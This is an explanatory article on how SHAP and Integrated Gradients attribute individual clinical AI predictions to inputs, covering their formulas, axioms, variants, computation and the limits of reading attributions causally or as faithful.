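# Explaining individual clinical AI predictions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the limits of these methods for deep networks

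## What an attribution for a single prediction is

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, or features. Each feature's attribution is a number representing its share of that prediction. In medicine the features may be laboratory values, samples of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or pixels of a scan, and the model is often a deep neural network, with millions of internal weights that no doctor could interpret by reading them. Two methods recur in the clinical literature, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which defines a feature's attribution as its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Integrated Gradients, also published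 in 2017, adds up the output's rate of change with respect to each feature along a straight line from a reference input to the patient's own. Both methods are applied to a trained network without changing it. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation methods in medicine but reports that researchers have reached no consensus on their reliability.

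### One patient, one bar chart

Suppose a network reads thirty measurements from an intensive-care patient and predicts a 30% risk of death. The screen shows a bar chart beside the prediction. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, has a bar of +12 percentage points. Age has a bar of +6, low blood pressure +5, and the other 27 measurements together −3.

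The patient is fictional, but clinical papers print charts like this. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients with hypertension using machine learning* shows them for two patients assessed by a neural network. For the patient whose death the network predicted, the largest contributions came from age, a severity score called APS-III and blood urea nitrogen. Bars can also point against the prediction. *Artificial intelligence forecasting mortality at an intensive care unit* shows a chart for a survivor whose probability of discharge was 0.9999 according to a model built from decision trees. Most of the bars point towards survival, but the one for pulse pressure points towards death.

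In the fictional case, the bars sum to 20 points because they cover the difference between the patient's prediction, 30%, and the network's output for a reference patient with unremarkable values, 10%. A single reference input like this is called a baseline. Some methods instead use a sample of reference patients, called a background set, and start from the average prediction for that sample. When the bars sum to the difference between the starting point and the prediction, writers on Integrated Gradients call this completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

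The chart shows only that lactate accounts for 12 points of the 20-point increase in the network's output relative to this reference patient, under this method's rule for dividing the increase. If the reference were a patient already in shock, the lactate bar might shrink or turn negative, even though the network and the patient being assessed were the same.

Completeness also fixes only the total. If a network adds 20 points only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low, the Shapley value gives each feature 10 points. With normal blood pressure, the output would have been 20 points lower, so a doctor who inferred a 10-point drop from the attribution would be wrong about the network itself. Overlapping features raise a similar problem. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on deaths in neurocritical care, credits both an organ-failure score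 and several of the measurements used to calculate it, and cautions against interpreting the values as independent or causal effects. The bars also don't show whether 30% is the right figure, since they add up to the output even when the network is badly calibrated.

The causal misreading is probably the most tempting one. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 patients from causal rules they had written, so they knew the right answer. They then trained a tree-based model to predict kidney disease and computed SHAP values for it. The model performed well on 100,000 further simulated patients, ranking a patient with the disease above one without it about 80% of the time, but its attributions differed from the causal rules in three places.

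- Smoking caused kidney disease by way of high blood pressure, but it came last among the predictors, because blood pressure already carried its information.
- Insulin prescriptions had the strongest association with the disease, though insulin had no effect on it. Diabetes caused both, and diabetes was not among the model's inputs.
- Higher age raised the risk in the rules and lowered it in the model. All the patients were in hospital, and since age and kidney disease each put people there, the younger ones were more likely to have come because of their kidneys.

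SHAP correctly described a model that reflected its data. A doctor who stopped the insulin because of its SHAP bar would have harmed the patient. The model was not a neural network, but the problem comes from the data, so it applies equally to deep networks.

People who ask for explanations of single decisions want different things from them. Cinà and colleagues see an attribution as one more finding for clinicians to weigh. For example, a doctor who sees that a model has treated a worrying laboratory value as harmless has a reason to distrust that prediction. Whether seeing attributions improves doctors' decisions is a question for experiments. Developers look for faults and may drop a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. Carriero and colleagues point out that patients want to know why they are at high risk and what they could do about it. These are causal questions, which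 an attribution alone does not answer. Lawmakers want people to be able to contest decisions that affect them.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people such a right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can demand that the organisation that used the system provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* also gives. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force a few days earlier and did not change that date. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The classification rules for those systems apply from 2 December 2027, according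 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear how much force the right has until then.

Article 86 covers fewer medical systems than its wording suggests. It applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but AI medical devices count as high-risk through Annex I, as Eglovitch explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026). A network that diagnoses disease from scans will therefore mostly fall outside the article. Annex III does cover software that ranks patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment, according to the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*. The article prescribes no method of explanation, so a bar chart might form part of one but is not required. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers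 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. People can hardly do so with an explanation that misdescribes the system that produced the output.

### The network, its gradient and its output

For the purposes of attribution, a trained network is a mathematical function. It takes a list of numbers, one per feature, and passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The function is differentiable at almost every point, so we can calculate how fast the output changes when any one input changes slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Software computes it in a single backward pass through the layers, the same calculation used in training.

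A gradient differs from the attributions in the bar chart because it measures only the effect of a small change from the patient's current values. For example, the network's risk curve may have flattened out at a lactate of 9 millimoles per litre. The gradient there is close to zero, even though the rise from a normal value of about 1 produced most of the risk. Integrated Gradients deals with this by accumulating gradients along the path from the baseline to the patient's values.

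It also matters whether the bars divide the probability or the logit, and readers have to guess which if the chart's axis has no label. With two outcomes, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a risk of 10% corresponds to −2.20 and a risk of 30% to −0.85. If the software explains the logit, the bars for the fictional patient sum to 1.35, and the effect of a bar of +1 in percentage points depends on the starting risk. It raises a risk of 1% to about 2.7%, 10% to about 23%, and 50% to about 73%.

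The attributions described here are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many patients, and researchers often make one by averaging the sizes of local attributions. A feature's global rank may therefore not show how much it contributed to a particular prediction. In *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients with hypertension using machine learning*, the top three features in the global ranking were the APS-III score, age and length of stay in intensive care, in that order. In the single patient whose death the network predicted, age and APS-III again pushed the prediction hardest towards death, but urea was third instead of length of stay.

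Attributions usually have the same shape as the input, as the documentation for SHAP's gradient-based software specifies. If the network predicts several diseases, each output has its own set of attributions. A table of laboratory values gets one number per column. A ten-second ECG with twelve leads and 500 samples a second gets 60,000 numbers, which software can draw as shading along the trace. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176, which form a heat map over the image, known as a saliency map.

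Cinà and colleagues observe that a health-record entry such as glucose has a clear meaning by itself, but a single pixel does not. If an attribution map highlights the kidney, the doctor can recognise the kidney but cannot tell whether the network responded to it or to something else in the same part of the image.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Three terms help describe the gap between what a doctor sees in a map and what the network used. Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the network's output depends on. Stability is how little the attribution changes under harmless changes to the input, the training run or the method's settings. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a medical expert would point to. People often use words like "reliable" or "meaningful" for all three, but an attribution can have any one of them without the others.

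A network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might learn to rely on a metal marker that one hospital's technicians place on the film. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. A saliency map that highlights the marker is faithful because the network relies on it, but not plausible because no radiologist would look there for pneumonia. The map may also be unstable. If the developers retrain the network from a different random start and it comes to depend on printed text in another corner, a faithful map will highlight that text instead, even though the prediction for the patient stays the same.

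A faulty program that shades the bottom edge of every film, whatever the network or patient, produces a map that is completely stable but neither faithful nor plausible. A map can also be plausible without being faithful or stable. If it is computed from too few random samples, it might happen to shade the cloudy patch of lung that a radiologist would circle, even though the network responds to the marker, and a second run might shade the heart instead.

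Plausibility is the easiest of the three to judge, and clinical papers rely on it. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* calls its SHAP profile "clinically coherent" because reduced consciousness, mechanical ventilation, lactate and failing circulation all raise the predicted risk. This is reassuring about the model if the attributions are faithful, but it does not test whether they are. An implausible attribution can also be faithful. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, the finding that older patients had a lower risk of kidney disease would seem wrong to any doctor, but it described the model correctly, and the pattern held among the hospital patients for whom the model was meant. Faithfulness is harder to test because, as Cinà and colleagues concede, there is no obvious ground truth to compare an explanation with, and users tend to believe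 explanations that confirm what they already think.

### SHAP is not in itself a gradient method

SHAP refers both to a quantity, the Shapley values of a model's prediction, and to a family of procedures that estimate it. Only some of these procedures use the network's internals, so listing SHAP among the gradient-based methods, as discussions of deep networks often do, is at best partly correct.

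KernelSHAP needs no gradient and no access to the network's weights, and SHAP's *API Reference* accordingly describes it as a method for "any function". It runs the network many times on altered copies of the patient's record, in which some features keep the patient's values and the rest take values from the background set, and then fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. A hospital could use it on a vendor's closed product, as long as the product returned an answer for each altered record. But it takes a lot of computation. Thirty features allow more than a billion combinations of kept and replaced values, so in practice the software tries a sample of them. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) notes that most methods that treat the model as a closed box rely on sampling, which makes them slow or their results variable.

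Two other SHAP methods use the structure of deep networks. DeepExplainer, the software's version of Deep SHAP, builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. It passes contributions backwards from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, using special rules instead of ordinary derivatives at the non-linear steps. GradientExplainer is the only one of the three that is a gradient method in the full sense. It requires a differentiable model and uses expected gradients, which is Integrated Gradients averaged over a background set.

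The procedures do not all converge on the same numbers, and sources disagree about how much this matters. SHAP's documentation calls the values from Integrated Gradients "a bit different" from SHAP values. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* holds that the two differ fundamentally, because Integrated Gradients approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of Shapley's idea to games with infinitely many players. Lundberg and Lee derive Deep SHAP from an approximation that assumes the input features are independent and the network is linear.

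A clinical paper that reports "SHAP values" without naming the procedure therefore omits information readers need. *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model*, which attributes predicted deaths after in-hospital cardiac arrest to patients' diagnosis codes, specifies Deep SHAP, so readers can ask whether its independence assumption is reasonable for diagnoses that tend to occur together. Evidence about one procedure also may not apply to another. An experiment that finds noisy gradients in very deep networks is evidence against GradientExplainer but not KernelSHAP. Sampling combinations of features introduces variation into KernelSHAP's results but does not affect DeepExplainer's.

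## How Integrated Gradients is computed

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients (IG) to solve a problem that already appears in a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common non-linear step in deep networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For a patient with x = 2, the gradient is 0, so an attribution based only on this gradient would assign the feature zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurred in the lactate curve.

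IG averages the gradient over the whole range from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full increase in the output.

### The formula and the algorithm

For a patient's input x, a baseline x′ and a network output F, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

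α runs from 0 to 1 and marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the patient. At α = 0.25, every feature has moved a quarter of the way from its baseline value to the patient's value, so a lactate that goes from 1 to 9 is at 3. The fraction is the output's rate of change with respect to feature i at that position, and the integral averages this rate over the line. The factor in front is the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value, and it converts the average rate into an amount of output. Any feature whose value equals its baseline value therefore gets zero, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters.

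Software replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline.
2. Create m inputs at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to the patient's input.
3. Run the network on each of them and compute the gradient of the chosen output.
4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the patient's value minus the baseline value.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though a highly non-linear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The steps don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute many at once. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports a measured time of about 1.6 milliseconds per step for the image network ResNet101, or roughly a third of a second for 200 steps.

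Completeness provides an error check. The exact attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so if the computed ones do not, the developer should add steps. In the one-input network, five steps fall at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in two features that cancel, and it does not detect a badly chosen baseline.

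### The axioms and what they single out

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the network. They proposed that an attribution method should have these properties:

- **Sensitivity.** If the patient and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Conversely, a feature that never affects the output must get zero.
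- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. A hospital that averages two networks' predictions could then average their charts.
- **Completeness.** The attributions must sum to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output.
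- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the patient and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity, as the saturated network shows. DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP builds, fails implementation invariance. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with two small networks:

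f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. For a patient at (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 1.5 to the first feature and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for f, but 2 and −1 for g. If a hospital using DeepLIFT replaced one network with the other, this patient's predicted risk would stay the same but the chart explaining it would change.

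IG is one of many path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. IG uses a straight line. The paper argued that IG is the only reasonable choice of its kind because only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity, and among them only the straight line always preserves symmetry. Other researchers later had to correct both claims.

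The claim about path methods came from an economic theorem on dividing the cost of a project among participants. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that in the economic setting, costs never fall when somebody asks for more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so the theorem does not directly apply to networks. They showed that attributions computed along a route that doubles back satisfy the same axioms but can be negative even for a function that never decreases. To exclude such routes, they added an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the patient's values. Every method that satisfies all the axioms is then an average over routes on which each feature moves in only one direction. Shapley values also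 belong to this class, because they average over routes that change one feature at a time.

Symmetry does not require a straight route, as Lerma and Lucas (2021) noted in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, because the axiom applies only when the two features have matching values. A route that is straight in those cases and bends in all others also satisfies it. They still saw no reason to give up the straight line, since it is the simplest route. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) added the requirement that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. Among methods that use one route and move each feature in one direction, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

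IG can also be derived from a rule for dividing products. If a score equals x₁² × x₂ and the baseline is zero, IG gives two thirds of the score to x₁ and one third to x₂, because x₁ appears twice in the multiplication and x₂ once. IG is the only method that divides all such products this way and behaves consistently when products approximate a smooth function.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each uniqueness result applies only within a class of methods fixed in advance. These results therefore give a clinician no reason to prefer IG to Shapley values unless the clinician has a reason to require a single path from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method.

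### A score that needs two abnormal values

Attributions can satisfy the axioms and still be ones that a doctor could easily misread. Suppose a score is high only when two measurements are both abnormal, so that f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), where each x is the distance above normal. A small network computes this exactly for non-negative values as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two measurements, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The points on the straight line from the baseline to the input are (α, 3α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The first measurement is smaller at every point after the baseline, so the output equals it and the gradient is (1, 0). Multiplying this gradient by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 3, gives attributions of 1 and 0.

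A chart would therefore show no bar for the second measurement, even though returning that measurement to normal would lower the score to 0. Sensitivity allows this because its first part covers only patients who differ from the baseline in one feature. The zero does reflect the fact that the second measurement was never the limiting one, so a small change in it would not alter the score. Shapley values give each measurement 1/2, and the 2017 paper calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

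When the two measurements are close, a small change in either can also reverse the attribution. At (1, 1.01), IG assigns the entire attribution to the first measurement, and at (1.01, 1) it assigns it all to the second. At exactly (1, 1), the line runs along a kink in the function, where the gradient does not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the equivalent case for the maximum of two inputs to show that IG is sometimes undefined.

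Software still returns an answer because it conventionally treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. It would give all the credit to x₂ for the network above and all of it to x₁ for the mirror-image network, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which violates both symmetry and implementation invariance. Exact ties are rare among laboratory values, but two yes-or-no diagnoses are always at (1, 1) when both are present and at (0, 0) in a baseline where both are absent. A trained network will seldom have a kink exactly along the line between these points, but a kink close to it could still divide the credit unevenly.

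### Choices for medical inputs

The developer must choose which output to explain. The 2017 paper defines IG for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but the method works equally well on a logit. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, worked out how the gradients differ. The gradient of a probability p contains the gradient of its logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so parts of the path where the network is already nearly certain contribute little to the attribution. With several diagnoses, the gradient of the probability also includes the gradients of the competing logits. A finding that only lowers the heart failure logit can therefore receive a positive attribution for the probability of pneumonia, though it receives none for the pneumonia logit.

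Diagnosis codes need an extra step, since no input lies halfway between having a code and not having it. Networks usually convert each code into a list of numbers, its embedding, and IG can interpolate between embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) did this for words, starting from an embedding of all zeros, and the same procedure works for codes. Adding up the attributions of an embedding's components gives one number per code and preserves completeness. Neither the all-zero embedding nor the points between it and a code's embedding correspond to a real code. Sundararajan and colleagues justify starting from zero by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. It is unclear whether this also holds for rare diagnosis codes, which may have small embeddings only because they seldom appeared in the training data.

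In a time series, each measurement at each moment is a separate feature. A developer can sum the attributions over time to get one number per variable, or across variables to get one per time step. The straight-line path from the baseline to the input changes all the features together. If the baseline for an ECG is a flat trace, the halfway input is the patient's trace at half its voltage. Low voltage is a clinical finding, so the gradients may partly reflect how the network responds to it.

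A colour image has red, green and blue values for every pixel, and IG gives each value its own attribution. Adding the three attributions gives one number per pixel for the saliency map, which is the method the 2017 paper used for its retinal images. The total stays the same, but a positive red attribution can cancel a negative green one. Some programs add the absolute values instead, which avoids the cancellation but breaks completeness and hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

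Survival networks predict the probability that a patient will still be alive at each future time, so their output is a curve instead of a single number. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) applies IG separately at every time point. This gives each feature its own curve of attributions. At any time, the attributions of all features sum to the patient's predicted survival probability minus the baseline patient's.

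A test of the approach used 10,000 simulated patients, with one feature that was harmful early on and protective later. Gradient-based explanations revealed this reversal in two kinds of network, CoxTime and DeepHit. A third, DeepSurv, could not learn the reversal because it assumes that a feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times. Its explanations therefore showed no reversal, which accurately reflected the model but not the simulated patients.

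These curves can rise and then fall even when a feature's effect on risk never changes, as Langbein and colleagues found in simulations. Survival probabilities tend to change less at the beginning and end of follow-up, so there is less difference to divide among the features at those times. A hump in the curve is therefore not evidence that a feature matters most in, say, the second year.

The same paper explains a network that predicts the survival of patients with brain tumours from tissue images, age, sex and two genetic markers. It uses expected gradients, so it compares each prediction with an average over patients. For a 43-year-old man, predicted survival was above average at first and below it later. The tissue image lowered his predicted survival at every time point. A mutation in an IDH gene, which is associated with a better prognosis, raised it throughout, but by less as time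 went on, a change that a bar chart for a single date would not show.

### Noise along the path

On images, IG often produces speckled maps, with attributions scattered over areas that have nothing to do with the prediction. Saturation, the problem IG was meant to overcome, is part of the cause. Miglani and colleagues tracked the output along the path for 2,500 everyday photographs and three networks. On average, 90% of the change in output occurred in the first 28% of the path in one network, 38% in another and 49% in the third. The rest of the path accounts for only 10% of the change, but its attributions were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large in overall size as those from the earlier part. Its large positive and negative values mostly cancel in the sum but remain visible in the map.

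Their remedy, Split IG, stops integrating once 90% of the change in output is complete. In tests that removed pixels in order of attribution, Split IG matched the networks' behaviour better than full IG, and its maps were less sensitive to noise added to the image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) also concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes quickly.

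Guided IG changes the path from the baseline to the input. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that irrelevant pixels can have large gradients even where the output hardly changes along IG's straight path. These gradients are similar from step to step, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. Of the pixels that have not reached their final values, Guided IG moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients at each step. The method keeps completeness, sensitivity, symmetry and implementation invariance. They do not claim linearity, which should fail in general because the path depends on the network. The steps cannot run in parallel because each depends on the one before. Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG needed about 20 times as much computation per step as IG.

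SmoothGrad keeps the same kind of path but averages the attributions over several copies of the patient's input, each with different random noise added. Langbein and colleagues describe the original version, which averages plain gradients, but the same procedure works with IG. Fifty noisy copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradients. The averaged attributions sum to the average output for the noisy copies, which may differ slightly from the prediction the doctor sees.

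Less speckle did not always help on medical images. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the plausibility of maps rather than their faithfulness. They scored how well each map separated the pixels that human annotators had marked from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Photographs (Inception network) | Retinal images (165) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
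| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, returning to the straight line at 20 points | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |

On photographs, both Guided IG and SmoothGrad improved on plain IG. On retinal images from a network that grades diabetic eye disease, both did worse than a simple edge detector, and Guided IG recovered only when the authors forced its path back to the straight line at regular intervals. They suggest that sparser maps may suit these images better than smoothed ones. A variant's success on photographs is therefore weak evidence that it will help with scans.

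Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), proposed by Myana and colleagues, can use the same straight line as IG but divides each step's change in output differently among the features. Feature i, with gradient gᵢ, gets a share proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), and the shares add up to one. A large value of the setting τ spreads the change almost evenly, while a small one concentrates it on the features with the steepest gradients. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3.

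ERIG needs about 25% more computation per step than IG. Across eleven image networks, its maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, but it performed about as well as the strongest competitor on faithfulness tests that rank pixels. Some of the gain over IG comes from differences in scale. For ResNet101, the largest change in the map under small disturbances was about 8,000 times smaller than with IG, but only about 28 times smaller relative to the size of the map and of the disturbance. The authors tested no medical images and warn that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness.

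The formula also has consequences that matter more for laboratory values than for photographs. Because exp(0) is 1, a feature with no effect on the output still gets a share of the attribution, which violates the second part of sensitivity. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), ERIG with τ = 3 gives about 0.58 and 0.42, while IG gives 1 and 0. ERIG would give exactly the same numbers for a network that returned x₁ and ignored x₂, so its more even split isn't necessarily fairer. Completeness holds with any number of steps, so checking it no longer shows whether enough steps were used.

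ERIG also loses information about direction. Within a step, all features get shares of the same sign, so when the output rises steadily, even a feature that lowers the risk gets a positive attribution. For the networks f and g at (3, 1), IG attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two features, while ERIG attributes 0.5 to each. When Myana and colleagues restored the sign of each gradient, the overlap between map and object on ResNet101 rose from 0.16 to 0.25, but the maps became less stable and did worse in the faithfulness tests.

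## How Shapley values are estimated for deep networks

For the score min(x₁, x₂), with a patient at (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients (IG) assigned the whole score to the first measurement. Shapley values divide the same score equally between the two measurements because the calculation changes them one at a time rather than together. It switches each measurement from its baseline value to the patient's value and records how much the output changes at each switch.

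Two measurements can be switched in two orders. Switching the first measurement first changes the input to (1, 0), where the score is still 0. Switching the second then raises the score to 1, so the second measurement gets all the credit. In the other order, the input passes through (0, 3), and the first measurement gets all the credit. Each measurement's average credit over the two orders is 1/2.

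### The formula and what singles it out

Let v(S) be the network's output when the features in a set S have the patient's values and the others have baseline values. With p features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all p! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in output from switching on feature i when the features in S are already on.

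Averaging over the orders in which features are switched on can hide what would happen to a particular patient. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 when the patient has neither. For a patient with both, the first symptom switched on adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's average contribution is +1. Yet curing the cough would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score between the symptoms, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to altered inputs, but this is evidence only that SHAP's explanations are plausible.

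Game theorists justify the formula by showing that only the Shapley value has four properties: completeness, symmetry, linearity and the second part of sensitivity (a feature that never matters gets zero). Here, these properties apply to v instead of to the network.

Lundberg and Lee started from a different list of conditions: local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution must not fall. They claimed that these three conditions made the symmetry property redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For the product x₁x₂x₃, with all values equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, a method that always switches the features from baseline to actual value in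 the order 1, 2, 3 attributes the whole output to the third. This method satisfies all three conditions, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each, so symmetry has to be included as a condition.

These properties concern v, which a network does not define. Someone has to choose what value to give the network in place of an absent feature, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice substantially affects the attributions. The calculations here fill in absent features from a baseline or a background set, without regard to the patient's other values.

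Even with the baseline fixed, the four properties do not settle the choice between Shapley values and IG. Once features can take intermediate values, Sundararajan and Najmi point out, infinitely many methods satisfy all four. Two further requirements separate them:

- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Shapley values satisfy this and IG does not. In the minimum example, raising the first measurement from 1 to 4 raises the score from 1 to 3, but the measurement's IG attribution falls from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1.5.
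- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions must be proportional to the features' values. IG satisfies this and Shapley values do not. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

A doctor might reasonably want either. In their comparison using the minimum function, Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a patient at (5, 1), but this is an error, since their formula gives 1/2 each.

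### From the edges of a cube to its diagonal

The two methods are more closely related than these examples suggest. Sundararajan and Najmi represent the baseline and the patient as opposite corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. Switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to the patient's values traces a path along the cube's edges, and each order of switching gives a different path. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all these paths, while IG uses only the straight diagonal through the cube's interior.

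One can move from Shapley values to IG by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate feature, and adding up the Shapley values of each original feature's steps. In the minimum example, the two measurements get 1/2 and 1/2 with one step each, 2/3 and 1/3 with two, and 3/4 and 1/4 with three. As m grows, the random walks concentrate around the diagonal and the attributions approach the IG values of 1 and 0. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value.

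The edges of the cube can pass through unrealistic inputs. An input that combines one patient's blood pressure with another's heart rate may resemble nobody in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that such combinations could produce artefacts in the attributions. IG's intermediate inputs can also be unrealistic, like the half-voltage ECG, but they change all features in proportion instead of mixing two records.

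### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The formula uses the value of v for every subset of features, and p features have 2ᵖ subsets. Thirty laboratory values and a background set of 100 patients would require more than 100 billion runs of the network. For an ECG of 60,000 samples, the number of subsets has more than 18,000 digits.

A simple remedy is to average over many randomly sampled orders. For each order, the software switches the features one by one and records each change in the output, which gives one marginal contribution per feature in about p runs of the network. In the minimum example, each sampled order gives the first measurement a contribution of either 0 or 1, so the average of 100 orders has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value of 0.5. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

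Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error, and in this example eliminates it. But as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, a single order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels already takes 10,000 runs, far more than IG needs for the whole attribution.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP replaces the average over orders with a regression. If the attributions described the network perfectly, v(S) would equal v with no features switched on plus the attributions of the features in S. No set of attributions achieves this for every subset when features interact. Lundberg and Lee showed, however, that the Shapley values are the best fit by weighted least squares, provided that each subset has the weight

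w(S) = (p − 1) / [ C(p, |S|) × |S| × (p − |S|) ]

where C(p, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The software proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred or a few thousand subsets, favouring those with high weights.
2. For each subset, run the network on altered copies of the patient's record, one per background patient, and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features were switched on, with the total fixed at the patient's output minus the average background output.
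4. Read off the coefficients as the attributions.

In the minimum example, either measurement alone gives an output of 0 and the two coefficients must sum to 1, so the least-squares fit is 1/2 each. With 30 features, a one-feature subset has about 40 million times the weight of any particular 15-feature subset. Very small subsets show what a feature does almost on its own, and very large ones show what is lost without it.

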